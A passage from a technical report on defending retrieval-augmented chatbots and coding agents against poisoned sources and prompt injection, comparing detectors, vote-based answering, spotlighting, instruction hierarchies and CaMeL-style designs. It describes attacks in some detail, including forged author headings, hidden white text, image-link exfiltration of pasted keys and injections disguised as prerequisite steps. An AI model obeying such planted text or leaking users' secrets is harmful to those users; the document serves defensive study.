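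People already exploit documentation in related ways. For example, a stranger registered the package name in Clerk's install command. Hiding an instruction in a page takes no more skill than that. To find out later whether its agents followed such an instruction, a company needs a record of the text they retrieved, because a log of their commands will show that a file left the machine but not why.

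## Screening sources and comparing passages

A false claim or hidden instruction can do harm only after the indexing program copies it, a search returns it and the model uses it. Builders can therefore screen text before it enters the index and again after each search. They can also have the model compare passages before it answers.

### Deciding what enters the index

The simplest measure is a list of accepted sources. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) shows the risk of a permissive list. Ask Astro answers questions about Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs. Its developers published it partly as a model for others to copy. Its index held the official manuals and a company blog, but also GitHub issues, Stack Overflow threads and code that users had submitted to a public registry. The indexing program skipped Stack Overflow answers with a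 score of zero or less, but otherwise treated strangers' text as just as authoritative as the manuals.

The auditors, who work for a security company, described an attacker who posts a fake discussion just before an indexing run and deletes it just after. The forum's moderators never see it, but it stays in the index because nothing removes deleted threads. Deleting a thread's passages from the index when the thread is deleted fixes this. Indexing only posts that have been public for some weeks would also help, although the chatbot would then have no information about the latest problems.

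Commenters can forge a passage's author if the name is stored in the text itself. Ask Astro pasted each issue and its comments into one text, with headings for the title, date and author. A commenter could type the same headings inside a comment, and the model would receive what looked like another thread, written by one of the company's engineers. The cleaning step also cut everything between a standard opening phrase and the last occurrence of a closing phrase, so a commenter who repeated the closing phrase could erase the comments in between. The developers have since corrected this code. Builders can avoid the forgery by taking the author's name from the forum's records and storing it as a label outside the text.

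Trail of Bits also recommends that people keep reviewing the index, because a forum's moderators have other goals. At two minutes each, reviewing the 13,824 forum threads in the ATLAS index would take about 460 hours. Reviewers may also miss attacks, as the readers in the README study did, though nobody had asked those readers to look for any.

It takes less work to keep separate collections for the manual and the forum, search the manual first, and turn to the forum only when the manual has no answer. This protects answers to questions that the manual covers, but not answers that depend on a forum reply alone. The separation can also fail. A fault in the library that connected Ask Astro to its vector store could have let someone read documents from a second collection in the same store by asking a specially worded question. Ask Astro's documents were all public, but a company that kept internal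 manuals in the same store as its public documents could have exposed them.

Invisible text is easier to deal with. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to recommend him in white text on a white background. Extracting the text without its formatting keeps the hidden instruction, so the extraction tool also has to detect text that a reader could not see. Many documentation sites hide genuine instructions until the reader clicks a tab for Windows or Linux, so the tool should not discard all hidden text. Filtering hidden text also does not catch a harmful setup step in plain view.

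OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice for programmers, also recommends in this entry that builders:

- accept data only from trusted and verified sources, and audit the collection regularly for hidden text and poisoning
- review the result when they combine data from different sources, and tag it by who may read it
- divide the vector store so that one group of users cannot retrieve another group's documents
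- keep detailed logs of retrieval that nobody can alter afterwards

In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of risks, which still includes vector stores, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The advice is sensible but comes without measurements. Tests of source labels are also easy to get wrong. When Kumar and Sahaym gave their planted passages invented authors, the author's name alone separated planted from genuine text perfectly, because the researchers had chosen the names. They therefore did not count any result that used the names. A list of accepted sources also can't help when an accepted page is at fault, like the official install instructions that name packages nobody owns.

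### Filtering what the search returns

After the search returns passages, a detector can remove suspicious ones before the model reads them. The oldest kind measures *perplexity*, or how unpredictable a text's words are to a language model. It catches nonsense strings like those the *ImportSnare* attack added to code, but it is little use against ordinary prose written by a language model, because such prose is very predictable.

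In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym compared ten detectors, three of which were their own program with different settings. They added PoisonedRAG's five planted passages per question to a collection of about 24,000 documents, and the search returned ten candidates for each question. PoisonedRAG's program copies the user's question to the front of every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym ran each detector first with the copied question in place and then with it deleted. The table gives results for six detectors.

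| Detector | What it removes | Planted passages missed, question copied in | Planted passages missed, question deleted | Genuine passages removed, question deleted | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Unpredictable text | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5 s |
| RAGuard | Passages whose parts differ in predictability, or with unusual similarity to the question | 19% | 76% | 6% | 0.5 s |
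| Duplicate filter | Copies and near-copies | 68% | 99% | 1% | under 0.001 s |
| RAGDefender | Groups of passages that resemble each other | 5% | 17% | 12% | 0.02 s |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Tight clusters of similar passages | 0% | 7% | 15% | 0.1 s |
| Contradiction check | Passages outside the largest group that agrees | 94% | 87% | 39% | 7 s |

The times are for a desktop processor without a graphics card. The researchers tested their own versions of RAGuard, the perplexity filter, the duplicate filter and the contradiction check, so the published originals might do somewhat better.

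RAGuard relied heavily on the copied question, which an attacker can leave out. Deleting it barely affected the attack, since the search still returned 93% of the passages. According to Thornton, RAGuard has limited effectiveness on technical texts, so it may also work poorly on software manuals.

TrustRAG and RAGDefender did much better because they look for clusters of similar passages, and PoisonedRAG plants five for each question. An attack such as CorruptRAG plants only one, so there is no cluster to find. Genuine documentation also contains clusters, such as manuals for successive versions. Neither detector was tested on that kind of material, but they could easily mistake two editions of a Mailwren page for an attack. In testing, TrustRAG removed 1% of genuine passages from the medical collection and 67% from the financial one.

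A detector can also remove planted text and leave the user with nothing. When the search returned only five passages, all five were planted for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG then left the model with no passages for 84. The attacker fails to spread a false answer but still achieves the aim of a blocker document.

Of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the setting that a builder would use. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which introduced RAGDefender, did report one. In its error analysis, RAGDefender removed no genuine passages and missed 3% of planted ones, which closely resembled genuine text. These results are far better than those in the later comparison.

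*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) points out that even a low false-alarm rate becomes a burden when attacks are rare. Suppose that planted text affects one question in 1,000, and that a detector catches every case but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other questions. In 10,000 questions, it raises 10 true alarms and about 100 false ones. If the chatbot declines to answer whenever the alarm goes off, most of the questions it refuses will be ones that planted text did not affect.

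A detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate can still miss planted passages. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the search scores, such as a large gap between them. With one planted passage per question, two of these detectors stopped 59 of 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. With five, they stopped none of 96. The likely reason is that a single planted passage scores far above the genuine passages retrieved with it, whereas five planted passages leave no genuine ones to compare against.

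A detector that works on style or scores also does not check whether a claim is true. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) found planted passages that its detector missed at every threshold, and concluded that catching them requires outside knowledge. For a default setting that has been changed in a manual, that knowledge would be the software's code.

### Answering from each passage separately

In ordinary retrieval, the model reads all the passages together, so an instruction in one planted passage can lead it to disregard the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RobustRAG that prevents this. The model answers the question from each passage separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. If a passage doesn't help, the model replies "I don't know". The program then combines the answers.

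The simplest way to combine answers is a vote, which works for multiple-choice questions. If the winner's lead over the second-placed answer among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted passages, nothing the attacker writes can change the result, because each planted passage adds at most one vote.

Suppose a user asks for the default value of `retry` in Mailwren 3.3, and the correct answer is 3. The search returns ten passages. Two are planted and give the default as 10. Five genuine passages give the correct value, and three don't give a default.

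| Passages | Right value on five pages | Right value on one page |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, "3" | 5 | 1 |
| Genuine, no answer | 3 | 7 |
| Planted, "10" | 2 | 2 |
| Result | 3 wins by 5 votes to 2 | 10 wins by 2 votes to 1 |

With five pages the genuine answer leads by 5, which is more than 2, so it is safe whatever the planted passages contain. With one page the lead is 1 and the defence fails. The defence even makes the planted answer more likely to be given, since a model that read all ten passages together might have noticed that the "3" came from the official manual. Documentation often has only one page that gives the answer. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that when planted passages outnumber the useful genuine ones, even a person could not find the right answer from the passages alone.

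Outdated pages also weaken the guarantee, because their answers are counted in the vote. If three passages give 3 and two from the old manual give 0, the correct answer leads by only one vote. An attacker who plants two more passages that give 0 then wins by 4 votes to 3, with text that merely agrees with a real manual. Filtering out old versions before the vote prevents this.

Free-text answers are harder to count, since "3" and "it retries three times" mean the same. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, drops the rare ones, and has the model write a final answer from the rest without seeing the passages again. A keyword survives if

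```
count  ≥  the smaller of  (a × n)  and  b

n = number of answers other than "I don't know"
```

The builder chooses a and b. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues used a = 0.2 and b = 3. In the five-page example n is 7, so the threshold is 1.4 and the program keeps both "3" and "10", leaving the model to choose between them. With their settings for long answers, a = 0.4 and b = 4, the threshold is 2.8 and the program keeps only "3". But the stricter setting is worse when only one page has the answer. In that case n is 3 and the threshold is 1.2, so the program discards the right value and keeps the planted one.

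In tests with ten passages from a Google search, one of them planted, the guarantee covered 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. It covered none when five of the ten were planted. The system still answered many of the questions without a guarantee correctly. At most 15% of the researchers' attacks succeeded, compared with 37% to 100% against ordinary retrieval. Without an attack, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary retrieval on most question sets, and answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are very weak by present standards, but the guarantee rests on counting and does not depend on the model's age.

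The method suits questions that a single passage can answer. If one page says that retries need an id and another explains how to create one, neither page is enough alone. The re-test by Dahal and Xiong is consistent with this. They adapted the keyword version to five retrieved passages and had another model judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. With one planted passage, the defence reduced endorsements from 42 to 20 in 100 on a set of mostly simple questions. On HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts, the number of answers containing the claim, a cruder measure, did not fall, because the defence removed 15 such answers and introduced 15 new ones.

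Their adapted version of the full TrustRAG system did better, with 7 endorsements instead of 42 on the simple questions and 11 instead of 35 on HotpotQA. After its filter, TrustRAG has the model weigh the passages against its own memory, which is little help with private software. It is also unclear how many correct answers TrustRAG loses, because the judging model could not tell whether its answers were right for about 70% of ordinary questions. Adding only an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 42 to 55 on the simple questions and from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA.

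Several later systems also offer some form of guarantee. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) checks passages for contradictions and takes their rank or reliability into account. In a documentation chatbot, one manual page might then outweigh two forum posts, if the builder has recorded the type of each source. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the model's internal representations of small groups of passages, but its standard test included only one planted passage in eight. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes passages whose representations are far from the others, and its guarantee holds only if most retrieved passages are legitimate.

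### Attackers who know the defence

RobustRAG's guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system, so the attacker's only remaining option is to plant more passages. Detectors have no such guarantee. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) introduced RAGuard, a detector, and tested it against planted text that GPT-4 or human writers had reworded to look genuine. But those tests did not make it robust to a simpler change, deleting the copied question from the planted text.

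Kumar and Sahaym tested their own detector against stronger attacks. It had learned, among other things, to treat short passages as likely to be planted. In the medical collection, padding planted passages to normal length with shuffled words raised the share it missed from 0% to 99%, and the share TrustRAG's first stage missed from 0% to 83%. In another test, an attacker could submit up to 500 variants of each document and learn whether each one got through. About 98% of the resulting documents passed. Anyone who can add pages to a public wiki and question the chatbot about them could run a slow version of this attack.

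A planted passage changed to evade detection may no longer match the question. When the researchers removed the copied question and the unusual length from the medical passages, the search returned only 18% of them, though the detector missed all of those. Imitating genuine passages worked much better. In the general collection, 86% of the imitations were still among the candidates, and the detector missed 95% of those.

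Other defences have resisted adapted attacks better. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) describes a filter that removes passages receiving an unusual share of the model's attention. Adapted attacks succeeded against it up to 35% of the time. Its false-alarm rate on clean results averaged 24%, but accuracy fell by only 4% to 6%, because losing one good passage among several seldom matters. It would matter more for a manual that gives each fact once. Attacks worded to avoid contradictions got past *ReliabilityRAG* more often but did less damage, because a passage that contradicts nothing is less likely to change the answer. *RAGSentinel* withstood attackers who could approximate its screening model, but whether it would withstand attackers who can query that model directly remains an open question.

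### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When screening fails, the builder needs to find the passage responsible. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes a button for users to report a wrong answer and a program that then looks for the texts that caused it. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) traces such texts even when the collection has changed since the answer, which the researchers simulated by adding ten related texts per question. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) looks for the characters within a passage that produced the error. It works from a log of what the search returned, which is one reason to keep the logs that OWASP recommends.

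A builder can do a simple version of this by hand, by running the question again with some of the passages removed. Removing them one at a time is not enough, because a single planted passage can produce the false answer. In Dahal and Xiong's tests with five planted passages per question, one was sufficient in 91 of 92 cases, so deleting any one would usually have left the answer unchanged. Running the question with each passage alone shows which ones produce the false answer. If the same wrong answer appears with no passages, the model's memory is a likelier cause.

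*Who Taught the Lie?* warns that an attacker could report correct answers as wrong to get accurate pages removed. A person should therefore check a page against the software before deleting it. If the page is wrong, its source also needs correcting, or the next indexing run will add the page back.

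## Limiting what a bad passage can cause

Screening misses some planted passages, and it seldom flags an outdated page in a manual the builder trusts. Once a bad passage is in the prompt, the harm depends on how the model treats it, what the surrounding program lets the model do, and whether anything checks the answer before someone acts on it.

### Marking and ranking text

The easiest measure is to mark which text comes from outsiders. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) calls this *spotlighting*. In the simplest form, the builder puts `<<` before a document and `>>` after it, and tells the model never to obey instructions between those symbols. An attacker who guesses the closing symbol can type it into his own page, so that whatever he writes next appears to be outside the marks. A variant called *datamarking* repeats a special character throughout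 the document, so a line of the Mailwren manual might read `If^retry^is^above^0`. The program adds the character to the attacker's words too, so a forged closing symbol no longer helps him.

*RAISED* (2026) describes a related method, *prompt sandwiching*, in which the program repeats the user's request after every text that a tool returns. Neither method requires training, but the repetition makes the prompt longer.

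AI companies also train models to rank instructions by who gave them, as *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) describes. The builder's and the user's instructions rank above anything in a document or a tool's output, and the model should reject a lower-ranking instruction that conflicts with a higher one. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary training teaches much the same lesson, because models in the training examples nearly always follow the builder's instructions. It is therefore essential to label text with its correct source. If an attacker can pass off his text as a message from the user, for example by copying the markers that open one, the model's training makes it more likely to obey him.

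Ranking instructions also helps only when they conflict. The harmful setup steps that Kao and colleagues added to README files did not conflict with anything the user had said, so a model that ranks instructions perfectly could still carry out those steps.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers can also train a model to ignore hidden instructions by using examples of them. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, obeyed planted instructions in only 2% of cases on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks such as paying bills and booking travel. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts, and a real attacker can keep rewriting the text until it works.

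*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. The attacks came mostly from a program that proposed an attack, ran it against the defended model, scored the result and improved the best attempts. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Meta SecAlign obeyed 2% of the fixed attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks, let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. PIGuard, a filter that looks for text resembling instructions, did best among the detectors but still let through 71%. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people found 265 working attacks against spotlighting.

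One text that defeated prompt sandwiching presented the attacker's steps as a check the user had to complete before the request could go ahead. Repeating the request does not help against this, because the model carries out the steps in order to fulfil it. The trick suits documentation especially well, since genuine manuals often list prerequisites.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, when the target was a detector, showed them its confidence score after each attempt. They wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, so their figures overstate the danger from someone who posts one hidden instruction on a forum. They still consider detectors useful against such attackers.

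*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who had a language model rewrite the planted text six times and learned only how often each version worked. The defence PIGuard had blocked every attack with fixed wording on GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. One successful text looked like an ordinary bill with the attacker's account number on it, and no sentence in it read as an instruction.

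*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) attributes the failure of earlier training to examples drawn from a handful of templates. It instead trains the model against a simulated attacker rewarded for variety, and teaches it to judge each step by the user's task. Across six adaptive attacks, the average attack success rate was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another. This is an improvement if it lasts, but the attackers had no access to the model's internals, and Meta SecAlign also looked strong until outsiders attacked it.

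Anthropic tested attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time, and 2.05% of the time when separate programs called probes inspected each tool result before the model acted on it. A stronger attacker succeeded 56.87% of the time without the probes and 12.80% with them, and still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

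Every successful attack by the stronger attacker came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model to which Anthropic's cybersecurity filter diverts some requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but the filter had let those requests through, so they may have been easier to handle safely. For someone building an agent, the diversion also means that the agent is only as resistant to attack as the weakest model that may answer for it.

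### Leaving the attacker nothing to use

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue that protection has to come from rules outside the model, which apply no matter what a passage leads the model to attempt. They quote OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

The simplest such rule is to give the model no tool that can change anything. Mintlify's assistant, for example, has only read-only file commands. A hidden instruction can then affect only the answer, unless the answer itself can leak information.

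A leak requires a secret in the prompt and a way for it to get out. To keep other people's secrets out of the prompt, the program should use the access labels in the index to filter passages by the user's rights before the search ranks them. If it searches everything and only tells the model to keep some passages confidential, a hidden instruction can get the model to reveal them. Filtering after the search is safer than relying on the model but works badly, because forbidden passages may take most of the top-k places and leave the user with one or two results.

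The user's own secrets need a different rule, because she is allowed to see them. If she pastes in an error log that contains an access key, a planted passage can tell the model to add an image whose address points to the attacker's server and ends with the key. Her browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears, and the attacker reads the key in his server's records. The program can prevent this by never loading images from an answer and by showing a link only if the complete address is already in the index. To cite a source, the model then needs to write only a passage number, and the program adds the address from the passage's label.

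Comparing only the site's name in an address with a list of trusted sites is not enough. In the Context7 demonstration, the researchers sent the stolen files to their own code repository, and the list might well include the service that hosted it.

### Keeping outside text from choosing the action

An agent that sends emails or edits files needs to read untrusted text without following instructions in it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two language models and an ordinary program between them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes its parts.

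Suppose a user writes: "Look up the default for `retry` in Mailwren 3.3 and email it to ana@example.com." The first model, the planner, receives only this request. It writes a short program before anyone has opened the manual:

```
page  = search_docs("Mailwren 3.3 send_batch retry")
value = ask_reader(page, "default for retry", answer = number)
send_email(to = "ana@example.com", body = value)
```

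An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the lines in order. It labels every value with its origin and who may receive it, so `page` is labeled as coming from outside. The second model, the reader, receives the page but has no tools, and it must answer in the form the plan prescribes, here a number. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a written rule for that tool. A rule for `send_email` might require that the recipient's address come from the user.

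Suppose the page contains a hidden order to send the user's configuration file to a stranger. The reader may well try to follow it, but it can return only a number, and the plan already specifies the recipient. If the user had asked the agent to email the maintainer named on the page, the address would carry the outside label, so the interpreter would stop the call.

CaMeL does not protect against false statements. If a planted page gives the default as 10, or an outdated one gives it as 0, the number passes every check and reaches Ana. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL does not inspect the final answer, so a summary can pass a hidden instruction on to a person, who may follow it. CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types. People asking for help with software often paste in text from elsewhere, and CaMeL would treat a pasted forum post as the user's own words.

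### What the protection costs

Ma and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent completed with each defence when nobody was attacking it. The table shows two of their five models. The attack columns give the higher of the fixed-attack and adaptive-attack rates. Progent, another design that works outside the model, checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the user's request.

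| Defence | GPT-4o mini: tasks completed | GPT-4o mini: attacks that succeeded | Claude Haiku 4.5: tasks completed | Claude Haiku 4.5: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 70.2% | 1.8% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 70.2% | 1.8% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 63.2% | 0.5% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 40.4% | 0.5% |

With CaMeL, the attack rate did not exceed 1.8% on any of the five models, but the share of tasks completed fell from 63–90% to 26–53%. CaMeL's developers had reported a much smaller loss. According to their figures, as cited by Narisetty and colleagues, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model completed 84% of the tasks without CaMeL and 77% with it, while using about 2.8 times as many tokens. The choice of model probably explains much of the difference, because the planner has to write a correct program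 without seeing any of the data, and o3 was a stronger reasoner than the small, cheap models that Ma and colleagues mostly used. The loss may be smaller still with the leading models of late 2026, which neither test included.

Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attacks without CaMeL, so adding it stopped only about one more attack in a hundred while lowering the task completion rate by 30 points. That tradeoff is poor for an agent that drafts replies but reasonable for one that controls a company's servers, particularly since Anthropic's own tests show that a stronger attacker can achieve much more against newer models.

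Progent did badly on AgentDyn, a harder set of tasks that includes work with code repositories, although it looks like a good compromise in the table. With Progent, the share of AgentDyn tasks that GPT-4o mini completed fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. With ROPE, which blocks a sensitive value unless it can be traced to the user, the model completed 43.3%, and ROPE held attacks below 3%. Several researchers developed both ROPE and AgentDyn, so an outside comparison would be useful.

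These results are limited evidence of how well such designs resist determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues did not test any design of this type. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an adaptive attack on Progent that succeeded 2.6% of the time, no more often than the fixed attack, but it was a single handwritten template tested against a small model.

The designs suit some documentation tasks better than others. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much the user leaves to the text the agent reads. For Mailwren, "set `retry` to 2" leaves nothing open, "set `retry` to the value the manual recommends" leaves the value open, and "set up this project by following its README" leaves the actions themselves open. The adaptive attack on GPT-4o mini without a defence succeeded on 32% of requests that left nothing open, 61% of those that left a value open and 79% of those that left the actions open,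 though the last group had only 24 test cases.

Progent and similar designs kept attacks rare even there, largely because their rules for such requests often allowed only tools that read. An agent under those rules cannot finish the setup. A planner cannot know the steps in a README it has not read. When a developer asks an agent to follow a guide, protection therefore has to come from checks on each step and limits on the machine where the agent works.

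### Checking the answer

A program can check an answer before the user sees it or an agent acts on it. Most of these checks compare the answer with something other than the passages, so some of them also catch outdated advice.

| Check | Planted or invented content it catches | Outdated content it catches | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every package named is in the registry | Invented names that nobody has registered | Packages that their owners have removed | Any name an attacker has registered |
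| The package is established | New packages with names like `matplotlib_safe` | None | A popular package whose owner's account an attacker has taken over |
| Every function exists in the user's version | Invented functions and arguments | Functions that developers have renamed or dropped | A wrong value for a real setting |
| The code runs against that version | Calls that fail | Changes that cause an error | Changes in behaviour that cause no error, and insecure code |
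| A person approves each command | Whatever she recognises as odd | Whatever she knows to be old | Steps that look routine |

The first check is simple but weak, as the install command in Clerk's file showed. A program can judge whether a package is established by its age, its publisher and whether the project's own site or repository links to it. A rule against packages less than a few weeks old would have blocked the first installation in the llms.txt experiment. Download counts are weaker evidence, since scanners inflate them. Outdated advice passes this check easily, since an abandoned library often has a long history and many users. A company can be stricter and let its agents install only packages that someone has approved.

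Checking that the functions named in an answer exist requires the code or reference pages for the version the user runs. Such a check would reject `send_stream` for a Mailwren release that has dropped it. The check is imperfect in Python, because a program that finds `client.send_batch()` in an answer must first work out what type of object `client` is.

Running the code catches more problems, but the packages must be checked first, because installing a malicious one can do harm by itself. The test machine should hold no real keys and have no unrestricted internet access. A successful run proves little about defaults. If the manual gives an outdated default for `retry`, the program still runs without an error, and only a test in which a message fails to send would reveal the difference. A normal run also wouldn't expose a missing security check like the one in the code planted in *CodePoisonRAG*.

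### Asking a person

The last check on a coding agent is usually a person's approval. Tallam and Miller warn of *prompt fatigue*, in which users approve requests without reading them because there are so many. They propose asking less often by letting actions that only read open data go ahead, requiring a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. Installing a package needs the stronger approval, even though it may look like a change to the user's own files, because it runs a stranger's code with the developer's permissions.

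The person also needs to know what she is approving. A developer asked to approve the script in Mozilla's demonstration would not have seen the harmful commands, because the script did not contain them. Showing her the page the command came from, that page's date and the age of any package involved would help. None of this helps much if the harmful step looks like routine maintenance, as it did in the README study.

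In Claude Code's auto mode, software makes many of these decisions. According to Anthropic, the mode combines the probes with a second program that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. In 110 browser scenarios with auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1. But Anthropic had developed those attacks against an older model, and Rehberger reported an attack that usually got past auto mode in Claude Code.

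### A public chatbot and a coding agent

A public documentation chatbot doesn't need tools that change anything, and its index should hold only pages that anyone may read, so that it has no company secrets to leak. The builder should also block images and outside links in its answers, because a planted passage could use them to send out secrets that users paste into the chat. The main remaining danger is that someone copies a wrong answer. Checking package and function names against the user's version removes part of that danger, and citing the source with its date lets the user judge the rest. An internal chatbot needs the same protections and should also apply each user's access rights before it searches.

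A coding agent with a developer's permissions can read her keys, change her code and send both elsewhere, so one hidden instruction can do far more harm than a wrong answer. The most useful step is to reduce those permissions, for example by running the agent in a closed environment that contains one project, holds only keys that expire soon, and can reach only a short list of addresses. In the README study, only a block on outgoing traffic stopped OpenDevin. Package checks have to run before every installation, because no user reviews the agent's commands first. A closed environment gives little protection against outdated advice, because the mistaken change goes into the project itself. The developer still has to test that change against the software version she uses before she releases it.
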